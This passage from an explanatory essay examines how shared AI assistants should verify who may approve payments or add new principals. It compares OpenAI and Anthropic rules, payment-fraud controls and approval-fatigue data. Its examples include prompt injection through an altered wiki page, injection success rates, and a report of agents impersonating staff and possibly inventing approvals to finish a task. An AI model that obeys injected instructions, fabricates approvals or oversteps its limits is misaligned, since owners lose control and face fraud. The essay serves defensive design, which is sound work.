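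OpenAI also suggests recording the scope in a structured form that software can enforce. The sample record has fields for the permitted tools, a time limit, a maximum cost and restrictions on particular tools. It has no separate field for who may approve a change, which matters mainly when an agent has several users. A developer could name the approvers in the free-text field.

### What OpenAI changed in October 2026

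OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the chain of command now belongs to the first, faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the two versions and finds the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged".

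Some smaller changes affect who can direct an agent. OpenAI now tells the model not to get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly, so an orchestrator that lacks permission to make payments shouldn't ask a finance subagent to make them. OpenAI also now treats manipulation by third parties as a separate risk. Previously, it gave this as one example of how a model might come to pursue the wrong goal.

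Another change weakens a safeguard, at least on paper. The 2025 version had a root-level rule about limiting side effects, which included expanding permissions and delegating to a subagent. OpenAI has moved that rule to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets this, but adds that, according to Anthropic's model Opus, it made no practical difference because users could already authorize such things. That seems right for an assistant with one user, but if several people share an assistant, it matters which of them may waive the rule.

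The new text also warns the model against treating its prediction of what a user would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". The passage is about people who might change their minds on reflection, but the reasoning applies to approvals too. Even if an assistant correctly predicts that the manager would let Anna approve payments if asked, the manager still hasn't agreed to it.

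### A colleague who says she may now approve payments

Suppose the manager and a colleague use the same assistant in a shared workspace. The colleague writes that the owner has agreed to let her approve payments from now on. She then approves an invoice for £3,000.

If the standing instructions reserve payments for the manager, the colleague can't override them under either company's rules. Claude should treat her message as a user's unverified claim about what the operator wants, and a GPT model should put the developer-level instruction above the user-level one. If the colleague is telling the truth, the manager can easily change the standing instructions herself.

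The case is harder if the manager only typed her rule into the shared chat a month ago, because both women are then users. OpenAI's rule for instructions at the same level gives priority to the later message, which is the colleague's. The rule about scope favors the manager, because only the original user may approve a change.

The model has to know that two people are writing to apply the rule about scope. OpenAI uses the user role for end users' messages and for miscellaneous other data supplied to the model. Unless the software adds reliable names, the colleague's message could look like the manager changing her mind. Claude would face the same difficulty, since Anthropic's ceiling on trust distinguishes operators from users but not one user from another.

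If nobody has written a rule about payments, the model has to use its judgment. Anthropic wants Claude to ask for clarification when a request is truly ambiguous, but it also lists asking too many questions during simple tasks as one way Claude can be annoying. OpenAI tells its models to err on the side of asking before any potentially costly action if they aren't sure where an instruction came from. Under either set of guidance, the model would probably ask before making a £3,000 payment.

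But the answer is only useful if it comes from the right person. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on a company wiki. An attacker has altered the page, adding instructions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The model should ask the user to confirm before doing any of this. Asking works here because the user's authority is clear, but in the shared workspace, the colleague could read the assistant's question and answer it herself.

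A loosely worded grant could also lead a model to side with the colleague. Suppose the manager has written, "Believe what staff tell you about their roles." She was probably thinking of job titles. Anthropic asks Claude to look for the most plausible reading of what its principals want, which is a reason not to extend the instruction to payments, but a model could reasonably read it either way.

If a scheduling agent relays the manager's agreement instead, that report carries less weight under both companies' rules than the colleague's own message, because the agent isn't a principal. The assistant can use the report as a reason to contact the manager.

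Once she confirms the change, it is safest to record it in the standing instructions. She might write that the colleague may approve invoices of up to £500 from existing suppliers. Under either company's rules, no later message in the chat could then raise the limit.

### Who can join a shared assistant, and what it remembers

Some products avoid part of this problem by limiting what newcomers can access. When OpenAI introduced group chats in ChatGPT in November 2025, any member could invite others by sharing a link. ChatGPT did not use anyone's personal memory in the group or form new memories there, so a newcomer could steer the conversation but could not get ChatGPT to reveal what another member had told it in private.

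OpenClaw does roughly the opposite by default. It checks new contacts strictly, but everyone who passes shares one conversation. A looser check is acceptable when newcomers get access to little, but here each approval is a serious decision because it lets someone into the shared conversation.

Private information from memory is harder to protect when an assistant writes to other people on a user's behalf. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, describes an example from the new Spec. A user tells ChatGPT about her pregnancy in one conversation and later asks it to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. ChatGPT should leave the pregnancy out of the message. The model has to withhold a fact it has been given, whereas in a group chat the software never supplies that fact. Keeping the fact from the model is the stronger protection, but an assistant without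 any memory of its user would also be less help in choosing a restaurant.

Workplace agents raise a further question, because they can open files and send messages. An agent might act with the permissions of whoever is asking, with those of the person who set it up, or with those of an account of its own:

- If it uses the asker's permissions, a new member of the workspace gains nothing that she couldn't already open herself.
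- If it uses the permissions of the person who set it up, it can become a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler, with every colleague able to name a file.
- If it has its own account, everyone in the workspace can ask for whatever that account can reach. The firm can at least keep the account small.

OpenAI lists agent identity among the measures it uses to run persistent agents in its own business, along with sandboxing and automatic review. A separate identity makes it easier to trace which agent took an action, but the firm would also need to record which person asked for it.

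Agents can also share a workspace. *Where the check lives* (2026) describes a test version of Projects, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in which several Claude sessions work together. The software labels the first message to a new session as coming from a principal and adds the sentence "A peer session cannot grant escalation." It labels a note from a coordinating session as written by another Claude session, not by the user. The model therefore sees the rule about relayed approvals when it applies.

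The same article gives a reason to distrust what agents relay. It cites a report by the research group Epoch on 40 agents that were given an impossible task and told never to stop or conclude that it was impossible. Within three hours they had made 36,411 calls to a decoy service and impersonated staff. An agent that relays an approval may have misunderstood it, or made it up to finish its task.

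### Whether a trained rule can establish identity

The labels in Projects are text, and *Where the check lives* reports no sign that anything except the model enforces them. Other parts of the product do enforce limits, including a permission prompt on the user's desktop and a classifier that refuses some commands. But an attacker talks to the same model that has to respect the labels, and the article argues that this model can't also be the one doing the checking. It contrasts relying on the model with "complete mediation", a principle from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper that requires a system to check every access to every object for authority.

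*Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution* objects that publishing the rules helps impostors learn which signals earn more trust, and asks, "Are we sure about making it this easy to impersonate an Anthropic developer?" Its example is a conversation with no standing instructions, which is unlikely to come from a vulnerable member of the public, but that is a poor reason to think it comes from Anthropic.

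This objection is weaker for claims that appear in the chat, because Anthropic already tells Claude to distrust them. Claude can follow such a rule without knowing who is writing, since it only has to notice that nothing supports the claim, and people gain little from reading the rule. The drawback is that Claude will also distrust true claims, including the colleague's if the manager really did agree.

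Anthropic tells Claude that it is not the only safeguard against misuse, since Anthropic and operators have their own. OpenAI likewise accepts that model behavior can't address every risk. It also points out that the application, never the model, sets each message's role. If the application works properly, a stranger therefore can't gain the developer role by claiming to be a developer in a message.

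That answers part of the objection, but it only separates the levels, so it doesn't distinguish the manager from her colleague when both write at the user level. OpenAI also concedes that a model reached through its API can't know whether there is a user separate from the developer.

Both companies admit that their models don't always follow the rules. Anthropic warns that Claude's behavior "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes the same words in its account of the new version.

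Earlier tests give some idea of the gap. The models Siu and colleagues tested carried out some unauthorized requests even when they had a list of permissions, and those Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested often let a named person do more than the user had allowed. The rewritten emails in the second set of tests contained invented permissions, much as the colleague's message would if she were lying. These tests included models from both companies, but they didn't isolate the effect of the written rules, so the results might have been worse without them.

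Moving the decision out of the model doesn't automatically solve the problem either. *Where the check lives* also reports results from CapScope, a test system built at Peking University. 46 of 75 injected attacks succeeded against a conventional list of forbidden actions, but only 3 did when software created capabilities outside the text the model reads.

The safer arrangement took an average of 316 seconds, compared with 145. The extra wait of nearly three minutes would be irritating for every room booking, but a firm could easily wait that long to add someone who can approve payments, which it does perhaps once or twice a year.

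## Payment rules and approval prompts: confirming through a separate channel

Firms already have a routine for one rare and risky change, a supplier's new bank account. The firm already plans to pay the supplier and will send the money to whatever account is on file, so a fraudster who changes the account number can receive the next payment without persuading anyone to pay.

### Calling the supplier back

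The fraudster typically breaks into the supplier's email account, or imitates its address, and writes that the supplier has changed banks. An employee updates the supplier's bank details, and the payment for the next genuine invoice goes to the fraudster.

US authorities call this and similar frauds business email compromise. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,768 complaints in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. Losses the year before were $2.77 billion.

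The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) advises firms to verify any change of account details through a second channel. An older FBI web page with the same title adds that people should look up the company's phone number themselves rather than use one from the message. A call to the number in a fraudster's email reaches the fraudster, just as the code from Meta's support assistant reached the newcomer.

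The FBI gives this advice without figures for how many frauds a call prevents, but its annual report describes a case in which a similar query worked. In April 2025, a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account. The receiving bank had frozen the account a month earlier, after a home buyer in Missouri sent $1.3 million there, so it asked the Oregon bank to check the instructions. They were false, and the Oregon bank issued a recall. The receiving bank asked only because an earlier victim had reported the account, whereas a firm that calls every supplier back doesn't depend on someone else having lost money first.

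### Tying an approval to one payment

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out "strong customer authentication", which requires at least two of three things from the payer: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint.

For remote payments, the bank must also show the payer the amount and the payee, and protect that display from tampering. The payer's approval produces a code that works only for that amount and payee. If malicious software changes €400 to €4,000 after the payer approves, the code becomes invalid. A payer can approve a batch of payments at once, but the code covers only the batch's total and its named payees.

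The check seems to work for cards. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), from the EU's banking regulator (EBA) and central bank (ECB), found that card payments within the European Economic Area made without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of those made with it in 2024. Banks choose which payments to exempt, so the two groups differ in other ways too. But banks are supposed to exempt the safer payments, which makes the higher fraud rate without authentication more convincing evidence that the check works.

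The evidence for bank transfers is less clear. Transfers with strong authentication had a higher fraud rate than those without it. The EBA and ECB think this is because the exempt transfers include many that fraudsters can hardly use, such as those between a customer's own accounts.

Fraudsters also increasingly manipulate payers into making the payment themselves. This accounted for 74% of transfer fraud by value in 2024, up from 65% the year before. The screen may show the correct amount and account number, and the payer approves the payment because they believe the fraudster's story. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from transfer fraud that year. The EBA (2025) concludes that strong authentication still works against the frauds it was designed for, but that manipulation needs other remedies.

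One remedy is for the bank to compare the payee's name with the account number before the transfer. Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026) reports that the final texts of new EU payment rules, published in April, extend this check to all credit transfers. Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* adds that the customer can be entitled to a refund if the bank fails to make the check.

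The payer's approval therefore shows only that the payer agreed to pay this account, while the call-back shows whether the account belongs to the supplier. An agent's owner may need both kinds of confirmation, for example when the manager of the small firm receives a pairing request under her new accountant's name.

### Two procedures for asking on another device

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which contain the rule against using email for out-of-band logins, also specify how the second channel should work. The service generates a random secret of at least six digits and sends it over one channel, and the user transfers it to the other. For example, she might type a code from her phone into the login page, or a code from the login page into an app on her phone. Each code works once and expires within ten minutes.

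NIST used to accept a third method, in which both screens showed a code and the user pressed "approve" if they matched. It dropped this method because people approved without comparing the codes. Attackers exploited the habit by sending one request after another until the user approved one to make them stop. Requiring the user to transfer the code from one screen to the other makes it more likely that the user is taking part in the login. NIST also doesn't accept a short list of codes to choose from, because the user might guess.

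Two other provisions would have helped Meta. Changing the phone number on file counts as adding a new means of authentication, which requires its own procedure, so an attacker can't just replace the number and then receive the codes. A code that a service sends to check an email address does not count as authentication.

Both channels can end on the same device, as long as the device doesn't pass information between them without the user's participation. An assistant that can operate the manager's phone might break this condition by reading the code in one app and typing it into another. NIST also warns that out-of-band codes don't resist phishing, since a fraudster can ask the user for the code. And the code confirms only a login, not what anyone will do after logging in.

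The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, has a procedure that comes closer to what an agent needs. It is called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, or CIBA, and lets a service ask for approval when the user isn't at the screen:

1. The client, here the assistant's software, contacts an authorization server directly. It names the user and the access it wants.
2. The server returns a reference number and sends a prompt to a device that the user has already registered.
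3. The user proves who she is on that device and approves or refuses.
4. If she approves, the server gives the client a token for the access.

The client can add a short message that appears on both the user's device and the client's screen, so that the user can match the prompt to the request. But if an agent writes that message, the manager could read "Update calendar settings" on her phone while approving access to the bank account.

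An extension to OAuth called Rich Authorization Requests reduces this problem. The client sends structured details, such as an amount and a payee, and the server can display them itself and limit the token to them. The agent can still ask for the wrong thing, but the manager sees what she would be granting.

In CIBA, the client also specifies which user receives the approval prompt. If a colleague requests control of the assistant and the client names her as the user, she will receive the prompt on her own phone and can approve her own request. The firm needs a separate rule that such requests go to the owner.

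### What a sound confirmation needs

Suppose a fraudster wants the office assistant to accept him as someone who can approve invoices. He could try to have the manager's confirmation request sent to himself, answer it in her place, or get her to approve one change while a different one takes effect. A sound confirmation process has to prevent all three.

The software must therefore ask an existing principal who is entitled to approve the request, using contact details that predate it. If the assistant changed the manager's phone number an hour ago because an email asked it to, calling the new number is no safer than calling the one on a fraudulent invoice.

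The question and the answer must also go through a channel the requester can't write to, which rules out any channel the agent controls. An approval button on the manager's laptop is a poor choice if the assistant can click anything on the screen. A phone the assistant can't access is better.

Finally, the prompt must show the exact change, taken from the record that the software will apply. A summary written by the agent can misstate what the person is approving. For a payment, the amount and payee are enough. For a new principal, the prompt should show at least:

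- the account's permanent identifier, as well as the name its holder gave
- what the newcomer may have the agent do, with any limits
- when the grant ends
- whether the newcomer may pass it on or add other people

The approval should then apply only to that record, as under the European payment rule. If anyone changes a £500 limit to £5,000, the manager has to approve the record again. An unanswered request should expire without taking effect. A ten-minute deadline is reasonable for someone trying to log in, but a manager in a meeting may need a day. Waiting is safe if the newcomer has no authority in the meantime.

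### Approvals inside the conversation

Many agents ask for approval in the same window where they do their work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) reported tests of an agent trained to ask before actions such as sending an email or completing a purchase. The agent asked in 91.0% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI considers this an underestimate, because many of the recorded failures were errors in the test.

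The agent did better on critical actions. It asked for confirmation every time before completing a financial transaction or editing permissions, such as those on a shared document, and 99.9% of the time before sending a high-stakes message. Editing permissions is the closest of these to adding a principal. On sensitive sites such as a bank's, a "watch mode" paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation.

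These tests measured whether the model asked, not whether the user read the question. They also relied on the model to decide when to ask, and an attacker might influence that decision. In the same system card, the agent resisted 95% of irrelevant instructions while using a visual browser, but only 67% of attacks that tried to make it fetch private data and send it out. An injected instruction that can make a model leak data may also make it skip a question. Software that holds every permission change until the owner answers would not have this weakness.

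OpenAI has since replaced that agent's model several times. *GPT-5.4 Thinking* and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) both include a section on user confirmations during computer use. The GPT-5.4 document covers a test for unnecessary confirmation requests, so OpenAI also treats asking too often as a fault.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that its coding agent asked for approval by default before running commands or changing files, and that users gradually stopped paying close attention to the prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion* cites an early figure from Anthropic that users approved 93% of them. By August 2026, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

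A high approval rate isn't proof of carelessness. Most of the commands were probably safe, and an attentive user would approve safe commands too. A test with commands known to be dangerous is better evidence. Hyrax, reporting on Anthropic's study, gives these results:

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands blocked | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 143 of 1,053 | 13.6% |
| Automated classifier | 937 of 1,053 | 89% |

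The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Hightower (2026) reports that, from 14 August, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode, in which the classifier does most of the reviewing.

The gap between the testers and the classifier is too large to dismiss, even though Anthropic has a commercial reason to want fewer prompts. It reports that business users of auto mode ship about 25% more code changes.

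The classifier can recognize a command that deletes a home directory, but it would be less help with a new principal. The manager, or someone else at the firm, may be the only person who knows whether she has hired a bookkeeper, and the classifier can't determine this without a record on the computer.

People may also pay more attention to questions of this kind. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, and infers that developers read plans carefully but approve individual commands by reflex. Users probably rejected some of those plans over taste rather than safety. Still, both a plan and a request to add a bookkeeper require users to decide what they want, which they know better than anyone.

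### Three positions on when to ask

A designer could have the software ask the owner to approve every addition. Nobody would then have to predict which additions are harmless, which is hard because software sometimes applies an approval more widely than the owner intended. The European rule for remote payments similarly requires strong authentication each time unless an exemption applies. But an agent may add many short-lived helpers, and the owner may come to approve them as automatically as the testers approved commands.

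A less demanding rule is to ask only when the grant outlasts the task or the newcomer can pass it on. The consequences of these grants are the hardest to foresee, because a permission with no end date may still be in force after the newcomer has left the firm, and one the newcomer can pass on may reach people the owner has never met. European banks may treat trusted payees similarly. The payer must authenticate strongly to add a payee to the trusted list or change the list, and the bank can then skip the check for later payments to that payee.

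In 2024, fraud made up about 0.004% of the value of transfers to trusted payees, compared with 0.001% for all transfers, which suggests some caution. The higher rate is still only €4 in every €100,000, which may be an acceptable loss for the convenience. But once a payer has put the wrong account on the list, there may be no further check to catch the mistake.

The rule also doesn't account for how much harm a brief grant can do. Someone with access for one minute, and no right to pass it on, can still send £20,000 abroad. The rule is safe only if the software also prompts for approval of any grant large enough to matter by itself.

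The third position is to ask the owner for approval only rarely. The owner lets newcomers in with very limited powers, receives a message about each newcomer, and undoes any mistakes. The European exemption for small payments also limits authority. A bank can skip strong authentication for remote payments of up to €30, but must apply it again after a run of such payments, limited to either €100 in total or five payments.

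Keeping an agent's authority narrow takes ongoing work. Anthropic describes its sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools, as safe but "high-maintenance" because somebody has to configure each new capability.

Even payments can't be reliably reversed. In 2025, the FBI used its process for freezing stolen funds in 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion, and froze 58% of the money. Victims had reported these cases and the FBI had decided to pursue them, so the share for all fraud is probably lower. The FBI tells victims to contact their bank immediately, but they can only do so once they notice the theft. Other mistakes, such as letting a newcomer read the manager's email, can't be reversed at all.

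### A week with 200 approvals and two new principals

Suppose the office assistant asks the manager for 200 routine approvals in one week, such as changing a file or sending a reply. Two more requests would each add a principal. In the first, a caterer's booking agent asks to choose one of four delivery times for Friday's lunch. Its access would end on Friday, and it couldn't pass that access on. In the second, a fraudster using the name of a bookkeeper the manager really has just hired asks to approve invoices of up to £500 each from now on.

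If all 202 requests appear in the chat, the two additions make up 1%. A manager as tired as the testers were after 50 prompts would block the false bookkeeper about one time in 20. Even if she were as fresh as they were at the start of a session, she would block it only about one time in six. These rates are only a rough guide, because the testers were reviewing computer commands and she isn't. But they suggest that asking her less often won't be enough unless the question is also easier to answer correctly.

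The three positions would give her different numbers of separate confirmations. The table also shows what would happen if the assistant created 30 subagents that week, each for a single harmless task:

| When the software asks | Confirmations | With 30 subagents | Loss to the false bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every addition | 2 | 32 | None, if she calls the real one first |
| When the grant lasts or the newcomer can pass it on | 1 | 1 | None, if she calls the real one first |
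| Rarely | 0 | 0 | Up to £6,000 in three days |

With only two new principals, asking her about both takes perhaps a minute longer than asking about one. The extra question does little good, since the worst the caterer's agent can do is deliver lunch at an inconvenient time. With the subagents, she would answer 31 questions about harmless helpers and one about a fraudster, and she might well approve the fraudster out of habit.

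The £6,000 assumes that the fraudster approves four false invoices a day and that the manager doesn't read the notice for three days:

4 × 3 × £500 = £6,000

If her bank froze 58% of this, she would still lose £2,520. She could limit the loss to £500 by capping the bookkeeper's total approvals at that amount for the first week. A real bookkeeper could then approve only one £500 invoice that week, so the manager would have to approve the others herself.

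None of these positions reduces the 200 routine approvals, which concern the assistant's actions rather than adding new principals. A classifier or tighter limits could remove most of them. The firm should at least keep any that remain off the phone she uses to confirm new principals, so that she doesn't get used to pressing "approve" there.

Under the second position, she gets only one confirmation, which shows an unfamiliar account, a limit of £500 per invoice and no end date. She did hire a bookkeeper, so she may see nothing wrong with it. To discover the fraud, she has to phone the bookkeeper on a number she already had and ask whether the account is his.
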